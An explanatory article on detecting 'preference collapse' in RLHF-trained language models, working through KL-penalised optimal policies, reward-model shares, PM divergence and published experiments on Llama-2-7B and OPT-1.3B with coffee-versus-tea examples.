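# Detecting preference collapse: how to check whether training on human feedback erases minority preferences

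## What is preference collapse, and what has to be compared to find it?

Preference collapse is the near-total disappearance of minority preferences from a trained language model's answers. It matters for questions on which people reasonably differ, such as what to drink with breakfast or how a government should reduce income inequality. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token from those probabilities, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers, and the model has a probability distribution over them. Training on human feedback changes this distribution. If three in ten people prefer tea but the trained model recommends coffee almost every time, the preference for tea has almost disappeared from its answers.

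Checking for preference collapse requires comparing the model's answers with what people want, the scores that guided its training, or its own earlier answers. These comparisons can give different results because of how the training works.

### Training on human feedback

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result, a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns it into an assistant, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the standard methods. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step version of RLHF that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

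The work begins with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any answer a single score, which is higher for answers the contractors would probably prefer.

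The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person judges the answers at this step, and the policy cannot learn from the scores anything that the reward model failed to learn from the contractors.

Comparisons are choices and rewards are numbers, so the second step needs an assumption that links them. Standard RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model:

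P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and only the difference between them matters. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance that a labeler prefers A, a difference of 0.85 in A's favor means about 70%, and a difference of 2.2 means about 90%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. Its reward model predicts the log odds that labelers judge a summary the better one, and is trained to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The difference between two rewards therefore reflects how lopsided the choice was as well as which answer won, so a minority that is outvoted on every comparison can still be visible in the reward model.

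The third step does not simply maximise reward. It maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is the model from which reinforcement learning starts, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy recommends coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%, and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Identical distributions give zero. The order matters (swapping the two gives about 0.31), and the divergence is infinite if the policy produces an answer that has zero probability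 under the reference policy.

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so a large β keeps the trained policy close to it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses β for the inverse quantity, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.

According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty is meant to keep the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and to deter the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", which would mean giving much the same answer every time. But the first theory of preference collapse attributes the collapse to this penalty.

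### What the term means

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They argue that the penalty transfers the reference policy's biases to the trained policy, even when the reward model fully represents human preferences. The term refers to the extreme case, in which "minority preferences are virtually disregarded".

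Later authors use the term more loosely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) applies it to training without any KL penalty, where the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer. The cause is different but the outcome is the same. For detection, it is better to define preference collapse by that outcome, as a policy share near zero for a class of answers that has a substantial share among people or in the reward model.

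An answer class is a set of differently worded answers that express the same choice. Xiao and colleagues use the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with one answer suggesting coffee and another suggesting tea. "How about a nice cup of Assam?" and "I would suggest tea" both belong to the tea class, and the share of tea is the combined probability of all answers in that class. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea. Real models will also suggest water or juice, so a tester can either add classes for these or, as Xiao and colleagues do with pairs of answers, ignore other answers and rescale the two shares to sum to one.

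The tester has to set numerical thresholds for "near zero" and "substantial" in advance. If 30% of people prefer tea but the model chooses it in only 1% of its answers, that would count as collapse under any sensible thresholds. If the model chose tea in 15% of its answers, it would be overweighting the majority, but that would hardly be a collapse.

The definition also applies only to prompts without a single correct answer. If 30% of people believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a model that never gave that answer would not have lost a preference worth keeping. Xiao and colleagues place the same limit on preference matching, their name for a policy that gives each answer in the share that the reward model implies.

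### Four sets of shares

Four different distributions over coffee and tea are in play.

An answer's population share is the fraction of people who rank it first, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) formally define it in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. These shares depend on which people are counted. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. The labelers were 40 contractors, whose preferences may well differ from those of the people who later use the product.

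Reward-model shares are calculated from the scores. Each answer's share is exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all the answers under consideration. With two answers this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of coffee gives coffee a 70% share and the other answer 30%.

An answer's reference share is how often the model gives it before reinforcement learning starts. These shares come from pretraining text and the contractors' demonstrations, not from votes.

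Policy shares are the same frequencies after reinforcement learning.

Four sets make six pairs, and each pair gives a different test. The figures in the table are invented.

| Comparison | What a gap reveals | Example (share of tea) |
|---|---|---|
| Population and reward model | The reward model misrepresents people, or learned from the wrong people | 30% of people, 4% in the reward model |
| Reward model and policy | Reinforcement learning failed to carry over a preference that the reward model holds | 30% in the reward model, 1% of answers |
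| Reference and policy | Reinforcement learning changed the answers, for better or worse | 25% before, 1% after |
| Population and reference | The preference was already scarce before reinforcement learning | 30% of people, 2% of early answers |
| Reference and reward model | The starting point and the training target pull apart | 2% of early answers, 30% in the reward model |
| Population and policy | The finished model does not reflect people, for whatever reason | 30% of people, 1% of answers |

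A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose 30% of people prefer tea, but the reward model puts tea at 2% and the policy recommends it in 2% of its answers. A measure that compares the policy with its reward model, such as Xiao and colleagues' preference matching divergence (PM divergence), would not detect a problem because the two match perfectly. But the tea drinkers' preference was already mostly lost in the reward model. The opposite error is also possible. If tea falls from 60% of answers before reinforcement learning to 30% afterwards, comparing the reference model with the policy shows a large loss, although the policy now matches people's preferences.

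### Three meanings of "minority preference"

The term "minority preference" has at least three meanings in the literature. The definition of preference collapse uses the simplest one, a preference that fewer than half of the relevant people hold on a given prompt. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. Each of those three options is a minority preference. A model that put 99% of its probability on the minimum wage would rarely give any of the answers that 45% of respondents chose.

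In other papers, a minority is a group of people whose preferences differ systematically across many prompts. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) models the public as sub-populations, each with its own preference distribution. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats the annotator's identity as "hidden context", which affects the choices but is not available to the reward model. Vegetarians are one such group. They judge answers about recipes, restaurants and packed lunches differently from most people, but side with the majority on many other prompts. Nobody can find such a group from one prompt, because the evidence is a pattern in the same person's answers to several.

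Even on one prompt, a 30% share for tea doesn't necessarily mean that 30% of people prefer tea. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish stable disagreement between people from momentary randomness and from choices that the form forced on people with no strict preference. Thirty people in a hundred might choose tea every time, or all hundred might choose it three times in ten, on a whim. Some of the votes for tea might also come from people who would have ticked "no preference" if the form had offered it. A model that always recommends coffee wrongs somebody in the first case, but it is much less clear that it does in the other two.

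Lastly, there are answers that a model rarely generates. This rarity describes only the model's output, so a rare answer can still be the majority's preference. For example, 70% of people in a country might prefer tea while a model suggests it only once in fifty answers. Length can also make an answer improbable. Xiao and colleagues point out that a response's probability is a product with one factor for each token, so long responses tend to have tiny probabilities whatever they recommend. This is another reason to measure shares over answer classes instead of single sentences.

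### Preference collapse and mode collapse

Mode collapse is a general loss of variety in a model's outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes this in language models, where post-trained models give more uniform outputs than their base models on tasks such as summarisation, reasoning and open-ended writing. Writers often treat mode collapse and preference collapse as the same thing. Slocum and colleagues, for example, use "mode collapse" for both the loss of minority views in survey answers and repetitive prose.

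Their illustration of repetitive prose shows mode collapse without preference collapse. They trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, and asked it for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Both stories they print feature a Dr. Amelia with an ailing father. The stories are repetitive, but no view has been lost, because no section of the public holds that fictional doctors should have some other name.

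Conversely, a model might answer the drink prompt with a flat white, an espresso, an iced latte or a Turkish coffee, with new wording and a different reason each time, but never suggest tea. A measure that counts distinct words or phrases would rate it as varied. Measures of variety therefore cannot replace a test for preference collapse, which has to sort the answers by what they recommend and then compare the result with people's preferences or with the reward model.

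Dierking and colleagues use a related term, default collapse, for when a model's answers to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective and rarely express alternatives. The definition involves no comparison with people's preferences, so default collapse can occur even where nearly everyone shares that perspective and there is no substantial minority to lose. They distinguish it from a loss of steerability, the ability to take up another perspective when instructed. A model that never suggests tea unasked may readily suggest it to a user who mentions disliking coffee. The policy shares in the drink example are shares of the answers to the neutral prompt, so they don't show how the model would answer that user.

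### What an outsider can observe

Researchers who run the training themselves can get all four sets. Xiao and colleagues worked with two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and trained their own reward models, so they could compute reference, reward-model and policy probabilities for the same pairs of answers.

A closed model is one that its developer offers as a service while keeping the weights private. An outsider can estimate its policy shares by submitting the drink prompt a few hundred times and counting the answers. Some services also report token probabilities. Dierking and colleagues used these to score multiple-choice options for versions of GPT-4.1 mini, a closed OpenAI model, by the probability each version assigned to each answer label as the first token. This avoids much of the sampling, but only works for questions with short, fixed answers. Anyone who can pay for a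 survey can estimate the population shares without access to the model, but the developer normally keeps the reward model and the reference policy private. The outsider can therefore make only one of the six comparisons, between population and policy. That comparison can show that tea is missing from the model's answers, but not whether the choice of labelers, the reward model or the reinforcement learning removed it.

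## Why can training remove a preference that the reward model still holds?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn a high average reward, not to give each answer in proportion to its support. The difference is clearest without the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues imagine a prompt with two possible answers, one of which 51% of labelers prefer. A reward model that has learned this split correctly gives that answer a reward only 0.04 higher than the other. But the policy earns the highest average reward by giving the majority's answer every time, so it never gives the answer that 49% of labelers prefer, even though the reward model is accurate.

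Standard RLHF does include the penalty, so what matters is how much of the minority's share the penalty preserves.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

This has an exact answer. Write π(y) for the probability of answer y under the policy, π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference policy, and r(y) for its reward. The objective is then the average, over the policy's answers, of

r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

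Since r(y) is the same as β ln exp(r(y)/β), this can be rearranged as

β × [ln(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) − ln π(y)]

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability, because it does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals −β × KL(π ‖ π\*) + β ln Z. The policy does not affect Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, that is, when π and π\* are identical. Xiao and colleagues take this formula from the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, and their own contribution is to treat it as a source of bias.

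The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact optimum, π\*. Real training may stop well short of π\*, which leaves the policy somewhere between the reference and π\*. Stopping early can therefore reduce the bias, but it doesn't change the optimum that training moves toward.

For two answers, Z cancels out:

odds of tea after training = odds of tea before training × exp((r(tea) − r(coffee)) / β)

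Suppose again that the reward model implies 70% for coffee and 30% for tea, a reward gap of 0.85. The table gives the share of tea in the best policy for three starting points and three values of β.

| Share of tea in the reference policy | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 4.5% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 48% | 30% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 89% | 79% | 0.2% |

Only the middle cell matches the reward model. With an even reference policy and β = 1, tea keeps its 30%.

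The reference policy is one source of distortion. If it recommends coffee 90% of the time, tea falls to 4.5% at β = 1, because the effects of its low starting share and lower reward multiply. The reference policy can also work against the majority. If it recommends tea 90% of the time, coffee gets only 21% of the answers, although 70% of people prefer it.

The other source is β. At β = 0.1, the reward gap is multiplied by ten, so tea falls to 0.02% even when it starts at 50%. At β = 10, tea's share barely changes from any of the three starting points.

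The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since only the ratio r/β enters the formula. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β may sometimes correct a reward model whose scores are badly scaled. This is possible, but β = 0.1 would be the right correction only if every gap in the reward model's scores were ten times too small. They also define the reward-model shares with r/β in most of their formulas, which counts any effect of β as part of the reward model. With that definition, the table's right-hand column would show no distortion from β, so anyone comparing a policy with its reward model needs to check which definition is in use.

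Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from their Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B models and computed the share of each within the pair. The reference policies' shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' shares were spread much more evenly. The formula leads to collapse under these conditions. But these were pairs of whole responses, so differences in length may account for much of the imbalance. The result doesn't establish that the reference policies were equally lopsided between answer classes such as coffee and tea.

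### Replacing the penalty

An obvious remedy is to measure the distance from the reference policy differently. The f-divergences are a large family of such measures that includes the KL divergence. Each one applies a convex function f to the ratio of an answer's probabilities under the trained and reference policies, then averages the result over the reference policy's answers.

Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the bias. A different f changes how the reward enters the formula, but the reference probability still multiplies the result, so an answer that was rare before training remains at a disadvantage. The replacement also creates a new mismatch, because Bradley–Terry shares are exponential in the reward and only the KL divergence in this family produces an exponential. With any other f-divergence, the trained policy would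 not generally match the reward model's shares, even with a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

They therefore work backwards, looking for a term R(π) that depends only on an answer's own probability and makes the reward-model shares the best policy. Requiring the objective to be at its maximum there leads to the differential equation πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0, which has the solution

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

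The two constants don't affect which policy is best, because C₁ and C₂/π each average to an amount that is the same for every policy. The remaining term, −ln π, averages to the Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is.

In the drink example, suppose coffee has a reward of 0.85 and tea has a reward of 0. A policy that always recommends coffee scores 0.85 from the reward and nothing from the entropy. An even split scores 0.42 + 0.69, or about 1.12. Recommending coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% scores 0.59 + 0.61, or about 1.20, which is the highest score of any split.

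The weight on the entropy has to be exactly 1. Adding entropy to the objective is an old technique in reinforcement learning, but researchers usually tune its weight for higher reward. A weight of 0.1 would leave tea with 0.02%, just as β = 0.1 does with an even reference policy.

However, the method matches individual responses, so a class with more possible wordings gets a larger share. If there were 100 ways to suggest coffee and 300 ways to suggest tea, all with the rewards above, tea would receive 56% of the answers instead of 30%.

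In practice, the number of possible wordings causes a more basic problem. When Xiao and colleagues applied the entropy term directly to OPT-1.3B, the model stopped producing natural text. Its perplexity was 2343.56, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability the model gives to each token it writes, so a value of 7 is roughly equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Llama-2-7B did better, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 under the KL penalty, but one of its printed samples is mostly the word "thank" repeated.

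The likely cause is that almost all possible responses are nonsense. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. The entropy term pushes the model to spread probability over all of them, and the reward model's scores for meaningless text are unreliable. The reference policy introduced the bias, but it also kept the text fluent.

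The conditional version of the method is meant to keep the fluency and remove the bias. It applies the entropy term to text whose reference probability is above a threshold α, and the ordinary KL penalty to text below it. In theory, the policy then matches the reward model among responses above the threshold. With α = 0.3 and β = 1, perplexity was 7.94 for OPT-1.3B and 5.64 for Llama-2-7B, only slightly worse than with the KL penalty alone. Both policies were also closer to their reward models, as measured by PM divergence.

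This repair may not fully protect minority preferences. If the reference policy hardly ever suggests tea, tea answers may fall below the threshold, where the old penalty still applies. It is also unclear how far the guarantee applies to the experiments. The theory applies the threshold to the probability of a whole response, but a response of ordinary length almost never has a probability as high as 0.3, which suggests that the experiments applied the threshold token by token.

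### When the target itself has collapsed

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula and draw a broader conclusion. They argue that common settings make π\* itself concentrate on one or a few answers, so more computing power or better optimisation would not prevent the collapse. If training works by moving the policy towards π\*, a collapsed policy may therefore be a sign that training succeeded.

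A weak penalty is one such setting, and they give 0.001 as a commonly used value of its coefficient, β. At that value, if two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

Equal rewards can also leave an answer rare, even when the reward model scores it as highly as a common one. In training on mathematics, for example, every correct answer typically gets a reward of 1. The exponential factors then cancel, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Similarly, if the reward model scored coffee and tea equally but the reference policy recommended coffee 99% of the time and tea 1%, the best policy would still recommend coffee 99 times as often as tea, even with a weaker penalty.

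Many researchers expect the direction of the KL divergence to make a difference. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(policy ‖ reference), which has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution. The forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy), has a reputation for covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues explain that this intuition comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to data with several peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit several peaks in either direction. Under a forward KL penalty the best policy is

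π\*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The reference probability is still a factor, and a small β still concentrates the policy on the highest reward.

However, the drink example suggests that the penalty's direction matters more than they allow. With an even reference policy, the forward penalty gives tea about 32% at β = 1 and 5.6% at β = 0.1, compared with 0.02% under the reverse penalty at β = 0.1. Tea's share falls much more slowly under the forward penalty as β shrinks because the formula contains no exponential. It still approaches zero, and is about 0.06% at β = 0.001.

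When the answer with the higher reward is rarer under the reference policy, β determines which answer is more likely after training. The two are equally likely when the difference in reward equals β times the difference in their log probabilities under the reference policy. Suppose the reward model prefers coffee to tea 70 to 30, matching the majority's choice, but the reference policy recommends tea 90% of the time. Coffee becomes more likely than tea once β falls below about 0.39. At about 0.28 the policy matches the reward model's 70 to 30 split, and at 0.1 it almost never recommends tea. A match between the policy and the reward model at a single value of β can therefore be a coincidence.

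GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model already favoured before training. The researchers largely prevented this by adjusting the rewards so that all good answers had equal probability in the target distribution. This correction would be wrong for a preference held by 30% of people, because it would set the target at 50%.

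Their formula explains why training did not even out the two numbers: with equal rewards, the best policy keeps the original ratio between 1 and 2. It does not explain the runs in which training dropped one number altogether, sometimes the more common one. Explaining those runs requires looking at how the policy changes during training as well as at which policy is best.

### The pressure from expected return

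Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study this path. Expected return is another name for average reward. They reduce the problem to a policy that picks one outcome at a time, and follow its probabilities as training makes small continuous adjustments. With no penalty, the balance between two outcomes changes at the rate

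d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability because the policy samples common outcomes more often, so they receive more updates.

Suppose coffee has a reward of 0.85, tea has a reward of 0, and the model starts out equally likely to choose either. Coffee's advantage is then 0.42 and tea's is −0.42, and the logarithm of the ratio of coffee's probability to tea's grows at a rate of 0.42. Probability keeps shifting from tea to coffee as long as tea has any left.

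Training can also favor one outcome over another with the same reward. Suppose a model answers 1 in 50% of cases and 2 in 30%, and produces badly formatted text in the other 20%. Either number earns a reward of 1 and badly formatted text earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both numbers have an advantage of 0.2. But the model samples 1 more often, so 1 gets a push of 0.5 × 0.2 while 2 gets only 0.3 × 0.2. The answer 1 therefore becomes more common relative to 2, which further increases its share of the updates. Random variation in the samples can favor the other number early on, which may be why a few of the Qwen runs did not settle on 1.

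If every outcome has exactly the same reward, every advantage is zero and the equation from Sinha and colleagues predicts no movement. Their description of collapse as inevitable under expected return, even among outcomes with equal rewards, is therefore too strong. For the equation to predict collapse, some outcome must be worse, like the badly formatted text, so that the good ones have above-average rewards.

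They also write that the equation holds regardless of any KL penalty, but they derive it for an objective without one. A penalty pushes in the opposite direction, and π\* is the point where the two forces balance. In the drink example with β = 1 and an even reference policy, they balance at 30% tea, so there is no collapse. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the penalty opposes the pressure and needs careful tuning, which fits the mathematics better.

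Their experiments do suggest that the pressure is strong in practice. In a small grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. They trained a policy with an entropy term and GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each sampled answer with others from the same group. A policy that chose paths at random would have reached the destination with 35 paths 83% of the time, but the trained policy went there almost every time. They also trained Gemma-3 4B, another small open model, with a KL penalty on puzzles that had several valid solutions. In a causal reasoning task, GRPO's samples covered only 16% of the valid solutions, and 44% after they changed how the rewards were counted.

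The change divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage of being common. The policy then converges to shares proportional to the rewards. This works for puzzles with a reward of 0 or 1, but it is not preference matching. Adding 1 to both drinks' rewards leaves the Bradley–Terry shares unchanged, but under this method it would move tea from 0% to 35%.

### Why "almost zero" is enough

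One objection to speaking of collapse under a KL penalty is that the preference for tea is never strictly erased. The factor exp(r/β) is always positive, so the best policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference policy could produce.

This defence is weak because a share of 0.02% is about one answer in 4,800. A person who asked for a drink suggestion every day would wait around 13 years, on average, for the policy to suggest tea. A tester who collected 300 answers would have only a 6% chance of seeing tea at least once. Services often exclude very improbable tokens when they sample, which can reduce a tiny share to zero. The loss can also become hard to reverse in training, because the policy learns only from answers that it samples. Even if someone corrected the reward model to favour tea, the policy might go a long time without producing a tea answer to reward.

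The exact value of the small remaining probability can help identify the cause, but it has to be read directly. Shares of 0.02% and 0.0002% look the same in 300 samples.

### Signs that a detector can look for

In logarithms, the two-answer formula is a straight line:

ln(policy odds) = ln(reference odds) + reward gap / β

A developer who has all three models can check this across many prompts. If Xiao and colleagues are right that the reference policy causes the errors, answers that it rarely gave will fall short of their reward-model shares, and answers that it favoured, including some that most people reject, will exceed theirs.

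With a weak penalty, by contrast, training raises the odds of whichever answer has the higher reward, even where the reference policy was balanced, and raises them more where the reward gap is wider. Plotting the change in log odds against the reward gap should give a line with a slope of 1/β, and training again with a larger β should flatten the line. On prompts where the rewards are tied, the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues use predicts no change in the odds.

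If the odds change on those tied prompts, or change more than the line predicts on other prompts, the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe is a possible cause. If so, the answer that was more common early in training should usually become more common from one saved checkpoint to the next. When two answers start out almost equally common, runs with different random seeds should sometimes end up favouring different answers, whereas a stable difference in reward would favour the same answer every time.

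## How is a trained policy compared with its reward model?

Xiao and colleagues measure the gap between a policy and its reward model with PM divergence. They calculate it from pairs of answers because a language model's possible answers are too many to list. PM divergence fell when they replaced the ordinary KL penalty, but preference collapse is only one of several things that can change it.

### Calculating PM divergence

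For each test prompt, the tester follows four steps:

1. Generate two answers.
2. Compute the policy's probability for each whole answer, and divide both by their sum. This gives the policy shares within the pair.
3. Score both answers with the reward model and convert the scores to reward-model shares with the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. Calculate the KL divergence of the policy shares from the reward-model shares.

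PM divergence is the average result over all the test prompts. It is zero if the two sets of shares match on every pair.

Suppose the policy gives "I would suggest coffee" a probability of 0.0198 and "I would suggest tea" a probability of 0.0002. Their sum is 0.02, so the policy shares are 99% and 1%. The reward gap is again 0.85, so the reward-model shares are 70% and 30%. The result for this prompt is

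0.99 × ln(0.99/0.70) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.30) = 0.343 − 0.034 ≈ 0.31

The next table repeats the calculation for other policies, with the reward model still at 70% coffee and 30% tea. The last column swaps the two distributions, so the average uses the reward model's shares as weights.

| Share of tea in the policy | PM divergence | Divergence in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
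| 1% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 0.02% | 0.35 | 1.94 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| 99% | 1.14 | 2.62 |

PM divergence differs little between a policy that recommends tea once in a hundred answers and one that recommends it once in five thousand. For a policy that never recommended tea, the divergence would be −ln 0.70, or 0.36. For one that recommended tea almost every time, it would be about three times as large.

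This ceiling applies to every pair. If the policy completely drops the answer with the lower reward, the result is at most ln 2 (about 0.69), and it gets that high only when the reward model is almost evenly split. A result above 0.69 means that the policy gives the higher-scoring answer a smaller share than the reward model does. The reverse order is therefore better for detecting preference collapse, because it rises without limit as a minority's share approaches zero.

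### The results for Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B

Xiao and colleagues used full-hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. Each reward model had the same architecture as the language model it was used to train, except for an output layer that produced a score.

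They compared ordinary RLHF with the conditional version of their own method. PM divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (about 30%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (about 41%). These are the largest gains for each model, and they come from runs with different values of β (1 for Llama and 0.1 for OPT). For each setting, the table gives the best result from the three values of the threshold α that they tried.

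| Model and β | Ordinary RLHF | Conditional version | Reduction | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% | 131 → 256 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 26% | 115 → 253 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1.0 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% | 108 → 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% | 110 → 229 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 19% | 111 → 255 |
| OPT-1.3B, 1.0 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% | 89 → 241 |

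The conditional version had the lower divergence at all three thresholds in all six rows, but the size of the reduction is less certain. For OPT-1.3B at β = 1, it ranges from 7% to 24% depending on the threshold, and choosing the best threshold from the test results makes the method look better than it is. Each figure is also a single number, with no indication of how much it would vary between training runs.

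The rows also have different targets, because the reward-model shares here are calculated from the reward divided by β. If the reward model preferred coffee 70 to 30, a policy trained at β = 0.1 would match its target perfectly by recommending tea about once in five thousand answers. The divergence for ordinary RLHF on Llama-2-7B is lower at β = 0.1 than at β = 1, but this doesn't mean the β = 0.1 policy was closer to the reward model's learned preferences. A tester looking for preference collapse should leave the reward undivided and use the same target for every policy.

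Because of the 0.69 ceiling, lost minority preferences can account for at most 0.69 of Llama-2-7B's average of 2.23 at β = 1. The rest, at least two-thirds, must come from prompts where the policy gave the higher-scoring answer too small a share, which a policy that had simply amplified the majority would not do.

Both models are small and old, OPT-1.3B dating from 2022 and Llama-2-7B from 2023. There seems to be no published replication on newer ones.

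### Length and the choice of pairs

Answer length is a likely reason for the high averages. Xiao and colleagues suspect that it pushes their reference policies' pair shares towards 0 and 1, and a rough calculation supports this. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 4.82 under ordinary RLHF at β = 1, so a typical token had a probability of about one in five. At that rate, five extra tokens make an answer about 3,000 times less probable, and the shorter answer gets more than 99.9% of the pair's combined probability. If the reward model prefers the longer answer 70 to 30, that pair adds about 1.2 to the total, even if the policy recommends coffee and tea exactly as often as it should.

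Average PM divergence can be high when a policy gives nearly all the probability to one answer in each pair, even if its choices have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose the policy chooses that answer by length alone, and half the time it is the one the reward model scores higher. The average is then 0.78 on pairs that the reward model splits 70 to 30, and 1.20 on pairs that it splits 90 to 10. A policy that split every pair evenly would average 0.09 and 0.51. So anything that makes the policy's probabilities less extreme can lower PM divergence, even if the policy doesn't follow the reward model any better.

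The conditional version may have done this by making answers longer. Its policies wrote around 250 tokens on average, compared with about 110 under ordinary RLHF. Several settings averaged 256 or 257, which suggests that generation stopped at a limit of about 256. Two answers that both reach the limit have the same length, so length can no longer make one more probable than the other. This is an inference from the averages, and it may explain only part of the improvement, because over 250 tokens a difference of 0.05 in the average log probability per token still makes one answer about 270,000 times as probable as the other.

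Dividing each answer's log probability by its number of tokens would remove most of the effect of length. But the resulting shares would no longer measure how often the policy gives each of the two answers, which is what preference collapse is about.

A separate problem is that the definition of PM divergence doesn't specify which model generates the two answers. If the tester draws them from a policy that recommends coffee 99% of the time, only about 2% of the pairs will contain one coffee answer and one tea answer. Nearly all the rest will compare two coffee answers. As the collapse becomes more complete, fewer pairs can reveal it. Drawing the answers from the reference policy helps only if that policy still recommends tea reasonably often, so it is safer to deliberately pair a coffee answer with a tea answer.

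The choice of prompts also affects the comparison. Xiao and colleagues restrict preference matching to prompts without a single correct answer, but they average PM divergence over the general test set. One prompt in their printed samples is about which film won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 1955. A policy should put nearly all its probability on the right answer, but PM divergence would penalise it for doing so if the reward model were less certain.

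### The reference policy as a baseline

A divergence of 2.23 after reinforcement learning could mean that training moved the policy away from the reward model, or that the policy started far away and training did little to bring it closer. To tell these apart, the tester needs to calculate PM divergence for the reference policy on the same pairs. The published results don't include this baseline.

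Xiao and colleagues report the KL divergence between each trained policy and its reference policy. Under ordinary RLHF at β = 1, it was 0.01 for Llama-2-7B and 0.00 for OPT-1.3B. These look like averages per token, since the entropy figures reported beside them would be far too low for whole answers. Over an answer of 108 tokens, 0.01 per token adds up to only about 1, which is small compared with the differences that length creates. The policies had barely moved from their reference policies, so most of their divergence from the reward model was probably there before reinforcement learning started. This agrees with the theory that the KL penalty passes on the reference policy's biases, but it is not evidence that reinforcement learning erased preferences that the reference policy had expressed.

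The conditional version moved the policy further, to about 0.07 per token for Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and α = 0.3. The baseline therefore matters more here, because it would show how much of the movement was towards the reward model's preferences and how much was towards longer text.

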